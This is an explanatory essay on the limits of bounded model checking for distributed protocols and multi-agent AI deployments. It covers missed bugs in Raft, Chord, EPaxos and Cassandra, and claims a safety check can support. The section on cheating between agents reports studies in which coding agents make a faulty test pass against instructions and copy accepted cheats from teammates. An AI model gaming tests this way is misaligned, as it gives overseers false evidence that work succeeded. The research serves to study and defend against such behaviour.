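By step 15, two of the three replicas have voted for no dependencies, so that decision should be final. But when P3 joins ballot 3, the new ballot number overwrites the one it had stored, which makes its outdated vote look like the newest. If P3 had stored the ballot it last joined and the ballot it last voted in as separate numbers, it would have reported a vote from ballot 1, and P1 would have kept "no dependencies". Instead, P1 adopts the outdated vote and must run c1 before c2, while P2 can run them in either order, so their data can diverge.

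The counterexample uses a small configuration of three replicas, the fewest that can survive a crash. Even so, Sutra reports that TLC could not search the states around it in a reasonable time. Sutra added a counter that forced the model through the counterexample's 24 steps in order, so TLC only had to confirm that the protocol allowed each one. The paper gives no bounds for any earlier check of the specification, so it is unclear whether anyone had run one.

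A search limited to twenty steps would have stopped four steps short of this violation. A limit on retries could have hidden it too. The run contains four recoveries, so a model that allows only three excludes it, even if TLC explores every state. (Sutra doesn't claim that the run is the shortest possible, so a shorter one may exist.)

Agents that take over each other's work can make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewing agent records when it last opened a build, but not when it approved the build. When the agent opens the build again, a week-old approval looks new.

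Ryabinin and colleagues also found that recovery can deadlock, even if clients submit only finitely many commands. They found that the TLA+ specification doesn't fully cover recovery. The existing proofs don't refer to the protocol's pseudocode, and they cover only a variant in which a replica decides in advance which other replicas it will contact.

Three replicas are also too few to test the smaller fast quorum that the full version of the protocol uses. A replica can commit a command quickly if enough replicas, called a fast quorum, agree at once. In a group of 2f + 1 replicas, of which up to f may crash, the simplified version that the 2013 paper describes in detail needs a fast quorum of 2f, while the full version needs only f + ⌊(f + 1)/2⌋. Both formulas give 2 for three replicas, but for five they give 4 and 3. An error that depends on the smaller quorum can therefore appear only with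 five or more replicas.

The difference matters because the missing ballot number is easy to add to the simplified version but hard to add correctly to the full one, whose recovery is more complex. Ryabinin and colleagues designed a replacement called EPaxos*, with a simpler recovery procedure, and proved it correct.

### Amazon: one error caught at 35 steps and another missed

Amazon's DynamoDB is a database that copies customers' data between data centres. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how Tim Rath, who designed the database's replication, tried to make sure it never lost data. He tested the code on a simulated network that dropped, duplicated and reordered messages, ran long stress tests on real machines, and wrote detailed informal proofs. The proofs exposed several bugs in early versions.

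Rath then wrote a TLA+ specification and ran TLC on ten eight-core machines. TLC found that the system could lose data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest run to the error had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the bug.

A search limited to 34 steps or fewer would have found no error in this design. Stopping early would have been tempting. If each step reached 50% more new states than the one before, searching to 35 steps would take over 400 times as much work as searching to 20.

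Thirty-five steps is not a safe limit for other teams either, because these are "high level steps" and a more detailed model would need more steps to reach the same error. Newcombe and colleagues don't say how many machines or messages the checked instance contained, so we know how many steps the error took but not how large a system it needed.

A 35-step error can matter in practice. Newcombe and colleagues report that Amazon has often seen combinations of events at least as complicated. Its storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests per second, a rate at which a one-in-a-billion event happens about every 15 minutes.

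Another Amazon team knew of a bug in its algorithm that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found it within seconds. The team had designed and reviewed a fix, but when an engineer added it to the specification, TLC reached the same problem by a different route. A second, stronger fix passed. A team that repairs a design after a counterexample therefore has to repeat the whole search, because the first fix would have passed a replay of the old counterexample.

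Amazon engineers also missed a liveness bug in a data structure in an internal lock manager. Checking the data structure had given them confidence in it, but they hadn't checked liveness. The same mistake is easy to make with the repaired two-agent lock. A complete search confirms that two agents never deploy at once, but it would also pass if one agent waited forever.

### Chord: small rings and long runs

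Chord, first presented in 2001, lets a large and changing group of computers find data without a central directory. The members form a ring ordered by their identifying numbers. Each member stores a pointer to the next, called its successor, and a spare pointer to the one after that. Members regularly check and repair their pointers as others join or fail. Chord's designers listed "provable correctness" among its main features.

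In 2012, Zave, in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, reported that none of the seven properties its designers had claimed as invariants held for the original version. Four of the seven are essential, because the protocol can never repair the ring once one of them fails. One essential property is that the network never splits into separate rings. It can fail with just two original members, numbered 25 and 60:

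1. Each of the two is the other's successor, so each one's spare pointer leads back to itself.
2. Member 31 joins between 25 and 60, and member 19 joins between 60 and 25. The old members now have new successors but haven't updated their spare pointers.
3. Members 31 and 19 both fail.
4. Members 25 and 60 switch to their spare pointers, and each now points only to itself.

The two members can no longer reach each other, and further repair cannot reconnect them. The run takes 14 events: two joins, eight events that work the new members into the ring, two failures and two switches.

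The Alloy Analyzer, which Zave used, could handle five to eight members but only runs of fewer than five events, and a typical counterexample had about 20. Zave therefore worked backwards by hand from a broken ring, then used Alloy to confirm the resulting run. The limit on members did not matter, because the same fault splits rings of every even size and misorders rings of every odd size from three upwards. *FORMAL METHODS IN NETWORKING*, a set of slides on Zave's website, mentions at least two earlier studies that checked Chord with a model checker called Mace and found none of these problems. The slides do not explain why the studies missed them.

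Alloy could also be used to show correctness through inductive invariants, which require testing single events instead of long runs. Zave used this method to prove that a version of Chord in which members join but never fail is correct, for networks within Alloy's size limit. Nobody knew a suitable invariant for the full protocol. Zave kept strengthening a candidate to exclude states that seemed unreachable and weakening it to admit states that seemed harmless, but this process often did not converge. In the 2012 paper, Zave could say only that an improved version "may be correct".

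A few years later, Zave (2015) found an invariant, and found that a ring needs at least one more member than the number of successor pointers each member stores to work correctly. A proof had been hard to find because of anomalies that occur only in small networks. So a small configuration can also fail in ways that a large one cannot. Such failures can still matter to a deployment of 2,000 agents, because only two or three may be running just after a restart.

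*Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) presents a corrected version of the Chord protocol with two proofs, an informal one for networks of any size and an Alloy analysis for small ones. The corrected protocol also needs a different starting point, because starting with a single member, as the original did, is unsafe. Zave first used Alloy to see which theorems were likely to be true, and later to guard against slips in the informal proof. The informal proof was still necessary because the Alloy results cover only networks up to a size limit. Slips are a real risk, since Zave later corrected a step in the published informal proof, in *How to Make Chord Correct*.

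### Raft: a change that the specification left out

Raft is a widely used algorithm that keeps a log of commands identical on several servers. It divides time into terms, each with at most one leader. A leader needs votes from a majority of the servers, and a log entry is committed, meaning permanent, once a majority has stored it. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one server, so a new leader always has the committed entries.

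Groups also need to replace servers. Raft's simpler method adds or removes one server at a time, so that every majority of the old group overlaps with every majority of the new one. In 2015, two students, Brandon Amos and Huanchen Zhang, tried to add this method to Raft's TLA+ specification for a class project, and Zhang found a counterexample by hand. Amos and Zhang (2015), in *Specifying and proving cluster membership for the Raft distributed consensus algorithm*, describe how a committed entry can disappear:

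1. Servers 1 to 4 form the group, and server 1 leads. It adds server 5, but only servers 1 and 5 store the new list of five members before server 1 goes offline.
2. Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2, which removes server 1 from the group. Servers 2 and 3 store the new list of three members. They are a majority of the three, so the removal is committed.
3. Server 1 returns. By its own list it needs three votes out of five, and it gets them from servers 1, 4 and 5.
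4. Server 1 copies its log to the others and erases the committed removal.

Each new list differs from the original by one server, but the two new lists differ from each other by two. A majority of the five-server list is three servers, and a majority of the three-server list is two. These add up to five, the total number of servers, so the two majorities need not overlap. If the group starts with five members instead, the majorities are four out of six and three out of four. These add up to seven, but there are only six servers, so at least one server must be in both majorities.

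The class report also contains a hand proof that a term never has two leaders. One step of that proof states that majorities of two such lists always overlap, which is true only if the original group has an odd number of members. The counterexample a few pages later contradicts it.

The original specification, which Amos and Zhang reprint in full, doesn't cover membership changes. It treats the set of servers as a constant and has no step that adds or removes one, so searching it could not have found the bug within any bounds. Schultz, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Analysis of a Logless Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol*, add that membership changes were also left out of the proof by Diego Ongaro, one of Raft's designers, and a later machine-checked proof in a framework called Verdi.

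It isn't clear that anyone had model-checked Raft before 2015. The mailing-list message *Model-checking the Raft spec* notes that the published specification has no invariants and no configuration file for TLC, and its writer supposes that Ongaro used the specification only for description and perhaps for proof. Amos and Zhang ran TLC on their extended version, but only on what they call "simple cases", and they give no bounds.

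A check limited to three nodes, as Yuan and colleagues advise, would have missed this bug even if the model had included membership changes. The bug needs a group with an even number of members. In a group of two, the second leader would need a vote from the first, which would refuse because its own log is newer. The smallest group that can fail has four members, and it can fail when two leaders each try to remove a different server.

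The counterexample would also have taken many steps to reach. In Ongaro's specification, an election with three votes takes 13 steps: one timeout, three requests for votes, two updates to the new term, three replies, three counts and one step in which the winner takes over. The counterexample has three elections, including the one that first made server 1 leader, so it takes about 39 steps, not counting those in which servers join or leave.

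Ongaro's fix requires a new leader to commit an entry from its own term before it changes the membership. Schultz and colleagues used a similar rule in a protocol for the database MongoDB and checked it with TLC. Their main check covered four servers, logs of up to two entries, and up to three terms and three versions of the membership list. It took eight hours and found no violation in about 345 million states. They also checked the narrower property that a term never has two leaders, using five servers and four terms, which gave 812 million states.

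Schultz and colleagues describe these checks as "necessarily, incomplete" and also proved the protocol safe by hand. But the bounds suit the known danger, because a fault like Raft's needs four servers and three terms. Other teams can put a known bug of the same kind back into their own model, and if the checker doesn't find it, their bounds are too small.

The membership of an AI agent deployment changes constantly as a coordinator starts new agents and stops idle ones. If agents vote on releases, each needs an up-to-date list of eligible voters. A model with a fixed pair of agents omits these membership changes, just as Raft's specification did.

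### Correct designs with faulty code

In Egalitarian Paxos, the code and the TLA+ specification contained the same mistake, although the pseudocode in the 2013 paper appears to be right. Code can also depart from a correct design. When engineers ask how they can know that the code implements the verified design, as they usually do, Newcombe and colleagues reply, "The answer is that we don't."

A program can differ greatly from the protocol it is said to implement. Zave looked at the websites of ten Chord implementations, and none stated which version of the protocol it followed. Other researchers had used a tool to infer invariants from a program described as Chord. One of these invariants would prevent a real Chord program from building a ring with more than one member, so Zave concluded that the program was fundamentally different from Chord. A proof about Chord would not have applied to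 that program.

Proving the code itself correct narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs of their code: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The proofs already covered any number of steps and participants, so a larger search would not have helped.

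Antithesis, a software-testing company, describes similar difficulties in Raft implementations. It believes these implementations would have far more bugs without a formal specification to start from. It attributes the remaining difficulties to imperfect programmers, including language models.

The deployment lock also depends on unverified code. Its proof assumes that an agent reads the lock file and writes its name there in a single action. If the file is on a network drive that sometimes returns an old copy, two agents that follow the rules can each see an empty file and start to deploy.

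### Causes of the missed errors

More computing power helps only if the search covered too few steps or participants, as with Cassandra's scale-dependent bugs. Bugs missed for other reasons require a change to the model, the property or the code. The checker did find the DynamoDB error, but the table includes it because a lower step limit would have hidden it.

| Cause | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
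| Too few steps | Chord | The ring can split after 14 events, but Alloy could search fewer than five |
| Too few steps | Egalitarian Paxos | Sutra's counterexample has 24 steps; the bounds of any earlier check are unknown |
| Too few steps, if the limit had been lower | DynamoDB | Any limit below 35 steps would have hidden the data loss |
| Too few participants, if the model had included membership changes | Raft | The fault needs four servers |
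| Omitted part | Raft | The specification had a fixed set of servers |
| Omitted part | Egalitarian Paxos | The specification did not cover recovery in full |
| Wrong property | Amazon's lock manager | Engineers did not check liveness, and a liveness bug escaped |
| Code unlike the model | IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi | Reviews and tests found 16 bugs despite machine-checked proofs |

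## Failures that appear only among many agents

The errors in Egalitarian Paxos, Chord and Raft can occur with four or fewer participants, so a small model that included the right steps could have exposed them. Other failures occur only when there are hundreds of participants.

The number of agents can matter in three ways. A large group can overload a shared resource and delay messages. An interaction that already happens between two agents, such as one copying the other's bad habit, can spread to many more. Some outcomes also require a minimum number of agents. For example, it might take at least 1,024 agents to pool a dangerous amount of authority.

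### Live servers declared dead

*Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) collects 38 bugs from seven storage and data-processing systems, with symptoms that typically appear only in large deployments. The best-documented cases come from Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many nodes. Nodes regularly exchange status messages, called gossip, which include the latest reports they have about other nodes. If a node receives nothing new about a peer for too long, it marks that peer as dead.

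One bug appeared when operators removed a node from a large cluster:

1. The departing node tells the others to redistribute its share of the data.
2. Every node calculates who will own what. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes, so doubling the cluster means about eight times as much work.
3. While a node calculates, incoming gossip waits, and the node keeps passing on outdated reports.
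4. Other nodes receive nothing new about some healthy peers and mark them as dead.
5. The delayed messages arrive, and the nodes mark those peers as alive again.

In the meantime, users may be unable to reach some of their data. The problem appeared in clusters of 200 or more nodes but not in a test with 128. In the tests, the calculation took from 0.001 to 4 seconds. By the cube rule alone, a calculation that takes 4 seconds with 256 nodes would take about two microseconds with two nodes.

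The problem kept returning as the code changed. Developers first reduced the calculation's work so that it grew roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Then a new feature split each node into many virtual ones, for example 256, and the calculation became too slow again. They redesigned it, but about a year later a new lock let the calculation block gossip again.

These bugs don't contradict the finding by Yuan and colleagues that three nodes were enough to reproduce 98% of failures. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues looked specifically for bugs that depend on scale, so their collection doesn't show how common such bugs are.

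### Why a model without processing time misses the fault

In an ordinary TLA+ model, steps have an order but no duration. Cassandra's developers chose a failure detector that was expected to scale well, but its design model and proof left out the time a node needs to process gossip while the cluster is changing. Adding nodes to such a model creates more interleavings but does not make any calculation take longer.

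Two simple models of the failure detector both fail to show the cluster size at which nodes start marking live peers as dead. The first lets a node mark a peer as dead only after the peer crashes, so these false deaths never occur at any cluster size. The second lets a node mark any peer as dead at any time, so false deaths occur with just two nodes. It is useful for checking that a false death does no damage, but an engineer can't use it to distinguish a healthy cluster of 50 nodes from an unstable one of 400.

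The deployment lock could fail in the same way. Suppose a lock service clears an agent's lock if it goes 30 seconds without processing a "still working" message from that agent. Each agent sends one every 10 seconds, and the service can process 50 messages per second, so it can keep up with at most 500 agents. With 2,000 agents, it needs 40 seconds to process one message from each, so it clears the lock of an agent that is still deploying. A second agent can then take the lock and deploy at the same time. The fault starts above 1,500 agents, so a trial with 1,000 would not reveal it.

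A two-agent model reveals the danger if the service in the model can clear a lock at any time. The fix is again to stop a deployment before clearing its lock. To find out whether the original design would fail at 2,000 agents, the team needs the message rates or a load test.

### Running 512 nodes on one computer

Few developers can afford to test on hundreds of machines. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues) describes a way to run the real code of up to 512 nodes on one 16-core computer. Running every processor-intensive calculation would distort the timing, because the nodes would compete for the processor. The tool therefore records how long each of these calculations takes and what it returns. In later runs, it replaces the calculation with a pause of the same length and supplies the recorded result.

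The tool reproduced ten known bugs. Stuardo and colleagues doubled the number of nodes from one test to the next.

| Nodes at which the symptoms appeared | Known bugs |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1 |
| 128 | 2 |
| 256 | 5 |
| 512 | 2 |

They also found four new bugs. The one in Cassandra appeared only with 512 nodes, where removing a single node caused others to declare live nodes dead almost 100,000 times. The other three were in the file system HDFS, whose coordinating node could stop responding for more than 40 seconds. Developers had already been looking for one of these three for four weeks. The start-up and rebalancing code in recent versions of two other databases, Riak and Voldemort, showed no such bugs at up to 512 nodes.

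A small test can reveal the cause of a scalability bug before symptoms appear. Stuardo and colleagues traced 52 of the 55 bugs in their expanded collection to loops over data that grow with the system. They could identify the growing lists by enlarging a cluster to only 30 nodes, then search the code for loops that used them. A team could similarly run 10, 20 and 30 agents and record the number of messages and the length of each agent's prompt. If every prompt includes a line about every other agent, a large enough group will fill the context window.

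### Cheating that passes from one agent to another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy each other's cheating. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were told not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

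Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than to working in a group. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, and without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams did.

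Two agents are enough for one to copy another's cheating. One accepted cheat in a shared record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. With three accepted cheats, the rates were 100% and 94%, so the first cheat caused most of the increase. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team therefore has to repeat even a two-agent test when it changes language models.

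How far cheating spreads depends on who can see whose work. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the free agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

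The planted cheat can't account for all of this. The first-round figure, 11% of 191, is about 21 agents, but only six could see the planted agent's work. Seeing teammates fail may be another cause. In a separate experiment by Vaid, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with less than 1% of those who saw an empty record.

The rate at which one agent copies another in a two-agent test gives a rough estimate of whether cheating will spread through a network. Let q be the chance that an agent copies a cheat it sees, and d the number of agents that see each cheat. While few agents have cheated, each cheat leads to about qd new ones in the next round, so cheating grows if qd is greater than 1. If each agent has six neighbours, q must be above about 17%. If all 2,000 agents read the same record, q only has to be above about 0.05%. A rate of 1% would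 look negligible in tests with two agents, but one cheat in that shared record would lead to about 20 more.

A formal model that lets any agent cheat at any time allows all these outcomes. But it doesn't show how likely many agents are to cheat together, which matters if a safeguard relies on them failing independently. Suppose three reviewers must approve each build, and each wrongly approves a bad one 7% of the time. If they judge independently, all three approve about one bad build in 2,900. If the second and third can see earlier approvals and copy a wrong one 94% of the time, as Vaid's agents did with accepted cheats, all three approve about one in 16.

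Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating starts in practice. Evidence from real deployments is also hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, but cautions that the agents that found the others' messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

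### Agents that share a resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams of agents that each served a different user but drew on the same resource.

In one setting, assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people filled a shared food order or made a group booking. One person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. The order matched the request in 56% to 68% of the runs where the agent had it in context, and in 19% to 36% of the runs where it didn't.

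Two agents are enough to produce this fault, because one can place the order before reading the other's message. Unlike the Cassandra bug, it depends only on the order of steps, so a model checker could find it without any timing information. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Claude Opus 5, 73% succeeded if checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without that block.

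The share of agents that act can also fall as a team grows, which a test with two agents cannot show. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The average number of active agents therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 with the first model and rose only from about 3.3 to 4 with the second. The comparison is imperfect because teams of different sizes worked on different scenarios.

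Whether the remedy worked also depended on size. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four and eight users beat the single coordinator, but teams serving 16 did not. Someone who tests a safeguard with four agents therefore can't assume it will work with 16.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an effect that tests of single agents would not reveal. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs with shared resources. In one condition, all nine prompts in a group contained the same number, and in the other, each contained a different number. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, divided differently among the groups. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.12 with the same number. For Gemini,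 the averages were 7.25 and 5.50. Agents with identical prompts presumably made the same choice too often and crowded onto one resource, which could also happen with two agents choosing between two resources.

### Safety checks that nobody owns

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders running the same language model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

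With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models with a small gap on this task did not always have a small gap on the second, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

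On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harmful results, or try to fix the ones they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the recommender gap, and the 16% figure was not statistically significant. The 84% figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the sepsis gap, because the researchers observed them instead of assigning them. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a coder responsible for the whole system's safety.

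The study compared one agent with nine, so it doesn't show how the gap changes with each added coder. Two coders may be enough to cause the failure, since each can leave the final test to the other. A model checker could find it with two coders if the model makes the final test optional and the property requires somebody to run it before release. The checker could not predict how often real coders would skip the test.

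### Conventions and tipping points

Some outcomes change direction or become certain only when a group exceeds a particular size. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list, gaining points if the names match and losing points if they don't. The agents remember their last five rounds but don't know they belong to a larger group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single name.

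Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. The measurements for Llama 3.1 suggest that this bias already appears in pairs. At first, the model chose the letters Q and M about equally often. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so two agents that disagreed would usually swap letters and disagree again. Given the measured probabilities, such a pair has a 47% chance of agreeing on M in the third round but only a 7% chance for Q. Whole groups also favoured M.

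Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on one of two names and planted agents that always used the other. The planted agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the language model and the name. A two-agent test can't represent a 2% minority, because one planted agent is already half the group. The 2% result came from groups of 48, where 2% is about one agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group of 2,000 would need 40 planted agents or one.

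*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) varied the group size in a version with two words. As groups grew, one word usually won more often, until it won every time. The size at which this happened differed widely.

| Language model and words | Effect of group size |
|---|---|
| Llama, "short" or "tall" | Two agents already produce the same winner every time |
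| Llama, "straight" or "gay" | Single agents prefer "straight", but groups of six or more favour "gay" |
| Qwen, "Black" or "White" | The winner remains uncertain until the group has about 10,000 agents |
| Llama, "old" or "young" | Beyond a certain size, groups increasingly fail to agree |

A test with two to five agents would miss the reversal in the second row. In the last row, small groups reach agreement but large ones may not, so a small test would give false reassurance about a liveness property.

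Flint and colleagues simulated large groups of agents from a table of probabilities instead of running 10,000 language models at once. An agent that remembers up to five rounds has 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories, and they measured how likely the language model was to choose each word with each memory. The simulations closely matched direct runs with language models. The method suits agents with very small memories, but a coding agent's notes and message history could not fit in such a table.

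### How a group can get stuck

Conformity appears in pairs as well. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* reports that two agents' opinions moved closer together during discussion for every model tested except Grok, usually after the first round. In larger groups, conformity can also make agents keep an opinion they wouldn't choose by themselves.

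De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent at random, told it what all the others thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. The probability that it chose opinion A closely followed

P = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agents' own preference for A.

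For example, let β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent then chooses A 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 4% of the time when everyone else supports B. A large group that starts out supporting B can therefore keep about 94% of its agents on B for a long time, even though each agent would lean towards A in an evenly divided group.

Two agents with the same values would escape B after about 50 updates on average. Once one agent switches to A, the other sees only support for A and will probably follow. In a group of 50, one switch barely changes the majority, so the agent usually returns to B. A two-agent test could measure how strongly agents conform but would not show how long a large group can stay stuck.

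In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group changed its view and kept the new one after the added agents left. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so restarting them one at a time would not have undone the change.

### Where more agents made no difference or helped

When a threshold depends on the share of agents, a moderately large group can represent a much larger one. De Marzo and colleagues report that the number of planted agents needed to tip a group grows in proportion to the group's size. In the naming game, groups of 200 needed about as many rounds to agree as groups of 24. Simulating 50 or 100 agents may therefore be enough to reveal this kind of effect, but simulating two would not.

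Team size alone also had almost no effect on cheating in Vaid's experiments. Among agents that saw an empty record, none of 155 cheated in teams of seven, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. In the large networks, where cheating had spread on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

More agents can also mean more warnings. In teams where one member had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two. Warnings worked less well when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. In a comparison that used one warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat had that label and 20% when it had no label.

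Large teams sometimes did better than a single agent. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave each urgent patient a separate agent, so the teams had 17 to 52 agents. Without special instructions, the Claude Opus 5 teams handled 70.5% of cases successfully, compared with 84.3% for one coordinator. After the researchers told the agents to insist on same-day appointments and act on information from any caller, the teams reached 95.3%.

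## Writing a safety claim the check can support

The team's check of two agents supports a much narrower claim than "the deployment is safe", and broader claims need new kinds of evidence. The five claims below, all about the repaired lock, range from what the search proved to nearly what the team wanted to announce.

### Five claims about one lock

The narrowest claim restates the result of the search:

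> In the lock model with two agents and one lock, no run of up to 20 steps reaches a state in which both agents are deploying.

To support the claim, the team needs to show that the solver found no violation in runs of up to 20 steps, and that with the same settings it finds the four-step violation when the old fault is put back in the model. A counterexample of 20 steps or fewer or contradictory starting conditions would defeat the claim.

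Removing the step limit gives a stronger claim:

> In the lock model with two agents and one lock, no run of any length reaches a state where both agents are deploying.

This requires a search of every reachable state, a step limit that reaches the completeness threshold (four steps for this model), or a proof by induction. A forgotten setting, such as one that makes TLC stop at a maximum depth, could leave the search incomplete.

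How much a test with a step limit can miss depends on the program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But Pérez-Acle also wrote a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. That program passed a test of a million steps, but whether it is safe is an open problem in mathematics.

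The next claim covers any number of modelled agents:

> In the lock model with any number of agents, no two agents are ever deploying at once.

To claim that the system is safe with any number of agents, the team needs either a cutoff theorem whose conditions it has checked against the model or a proof that an invariant holds for every number of agents. Checks of 10 or 50 agents that find no violations would make the claim more believable but would not prove it. A change to a rule, such as the one for clearing backlogs, can make the claim false.

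The first claim about real agents depends on software that holds them to the model. Here that software is a gate, which lets a release through only if it comes from the agent that holds the lock:

> As long as the lock and the gate work as specified and every release passes through the gate, no two of the 2,000 agents release software at the same time.

The team has to show that the gate blocks every relevant action the model leaves out, and that no other route leads to the live service. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) puts this kind of control just before an action leaves the agent for a program, a tool or the operating system, so one gate can cover agents from different makers that act on the same files and accounts. The claim fails if a forgotten password lets an agent reach the service directly, or if the log contains even one release that the model does not allow. The claim covers only the lock's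 safety property. In the *TraceFix* experiments, monitored agents committed no lock violations but still got stuck.

The team wanted to say that the deployment as a whole is safe. No check can test the word "safe", so the claim needs named harms and a rate:

> With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agents' jobs lead to a release that loses customers' data or interrupts the service for more than five minutes, as long as the language model, prompts, tools and workload stay as they were in the trial.

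The lock proof adds little support here because it rules out only one cause of such releases, so most of the evidence has to come from the working system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are each safe may be unsafe together. They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, and combining simulations, records of real use and deliberate attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, similarly argue for assuring the safe use of AI within a system instead of trying to show that the AI itself is safe. A higher failure rate in later use would show that the claim was false. The claim would no longer be valid with a new language model or a different workload. If a serious harm turned out to be missing from the list, the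 team would have claimed the wrong thing.

### Making the bounds true in the deployment

A bound in the model is only an assumption about the deployment until software enforces it. If the model gives each agent a queue of three messages, the real queue must also hold three, and the model must handle a fourth message the same way the software does. If the sender waits, the system can deadlock. If the queue drops the message, the receiver can be left waiting for it. Software should also count retries, because an agent might lose count or start again under a new job number.

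A limit on session length works only if the next session starts clean. The reset has to clear files, notes, unread messages, temporary passwords and scheduled jobs. If an agent schedules a release for midnight and its session ends at eleven, the release happens during a later session, and the checked model of that session does not include it.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends budgets for tool calls, spending and changes to outside systems, along with central "circuit breakers" that stop the agents. It warns that central control can slow parallel work and create a single point of failure. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists six kinds of thing that existing products restrict: tools and commands, files, networks, execution environments, code repositories or cloud resources, and credentials. The list doesn't include limits on the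 number of steps, messages or agents, so a team may have to add those itself.

Halting at a bound can cause harm too. If the software stops an agent halfway through a release, the servers may be left split between the old and new versions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a self-driving car's controller cannot simply switch off in traffic. They call for a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again.

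*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a design that needs to look only a short way ahead. A capable controller stays in charge while a simpler backup could still recover the system, and the backup takes over before recovery becomes impossible. In a release system, the gate would check before each action whether the rollback script could still restore the old version afterwards. If not, it would refuse the action and roll back. Checking one or two steps ahead is enough because the gate repeats the check before every action, but the team must separately prove that the rollback works from every state the team counts as recoverable.

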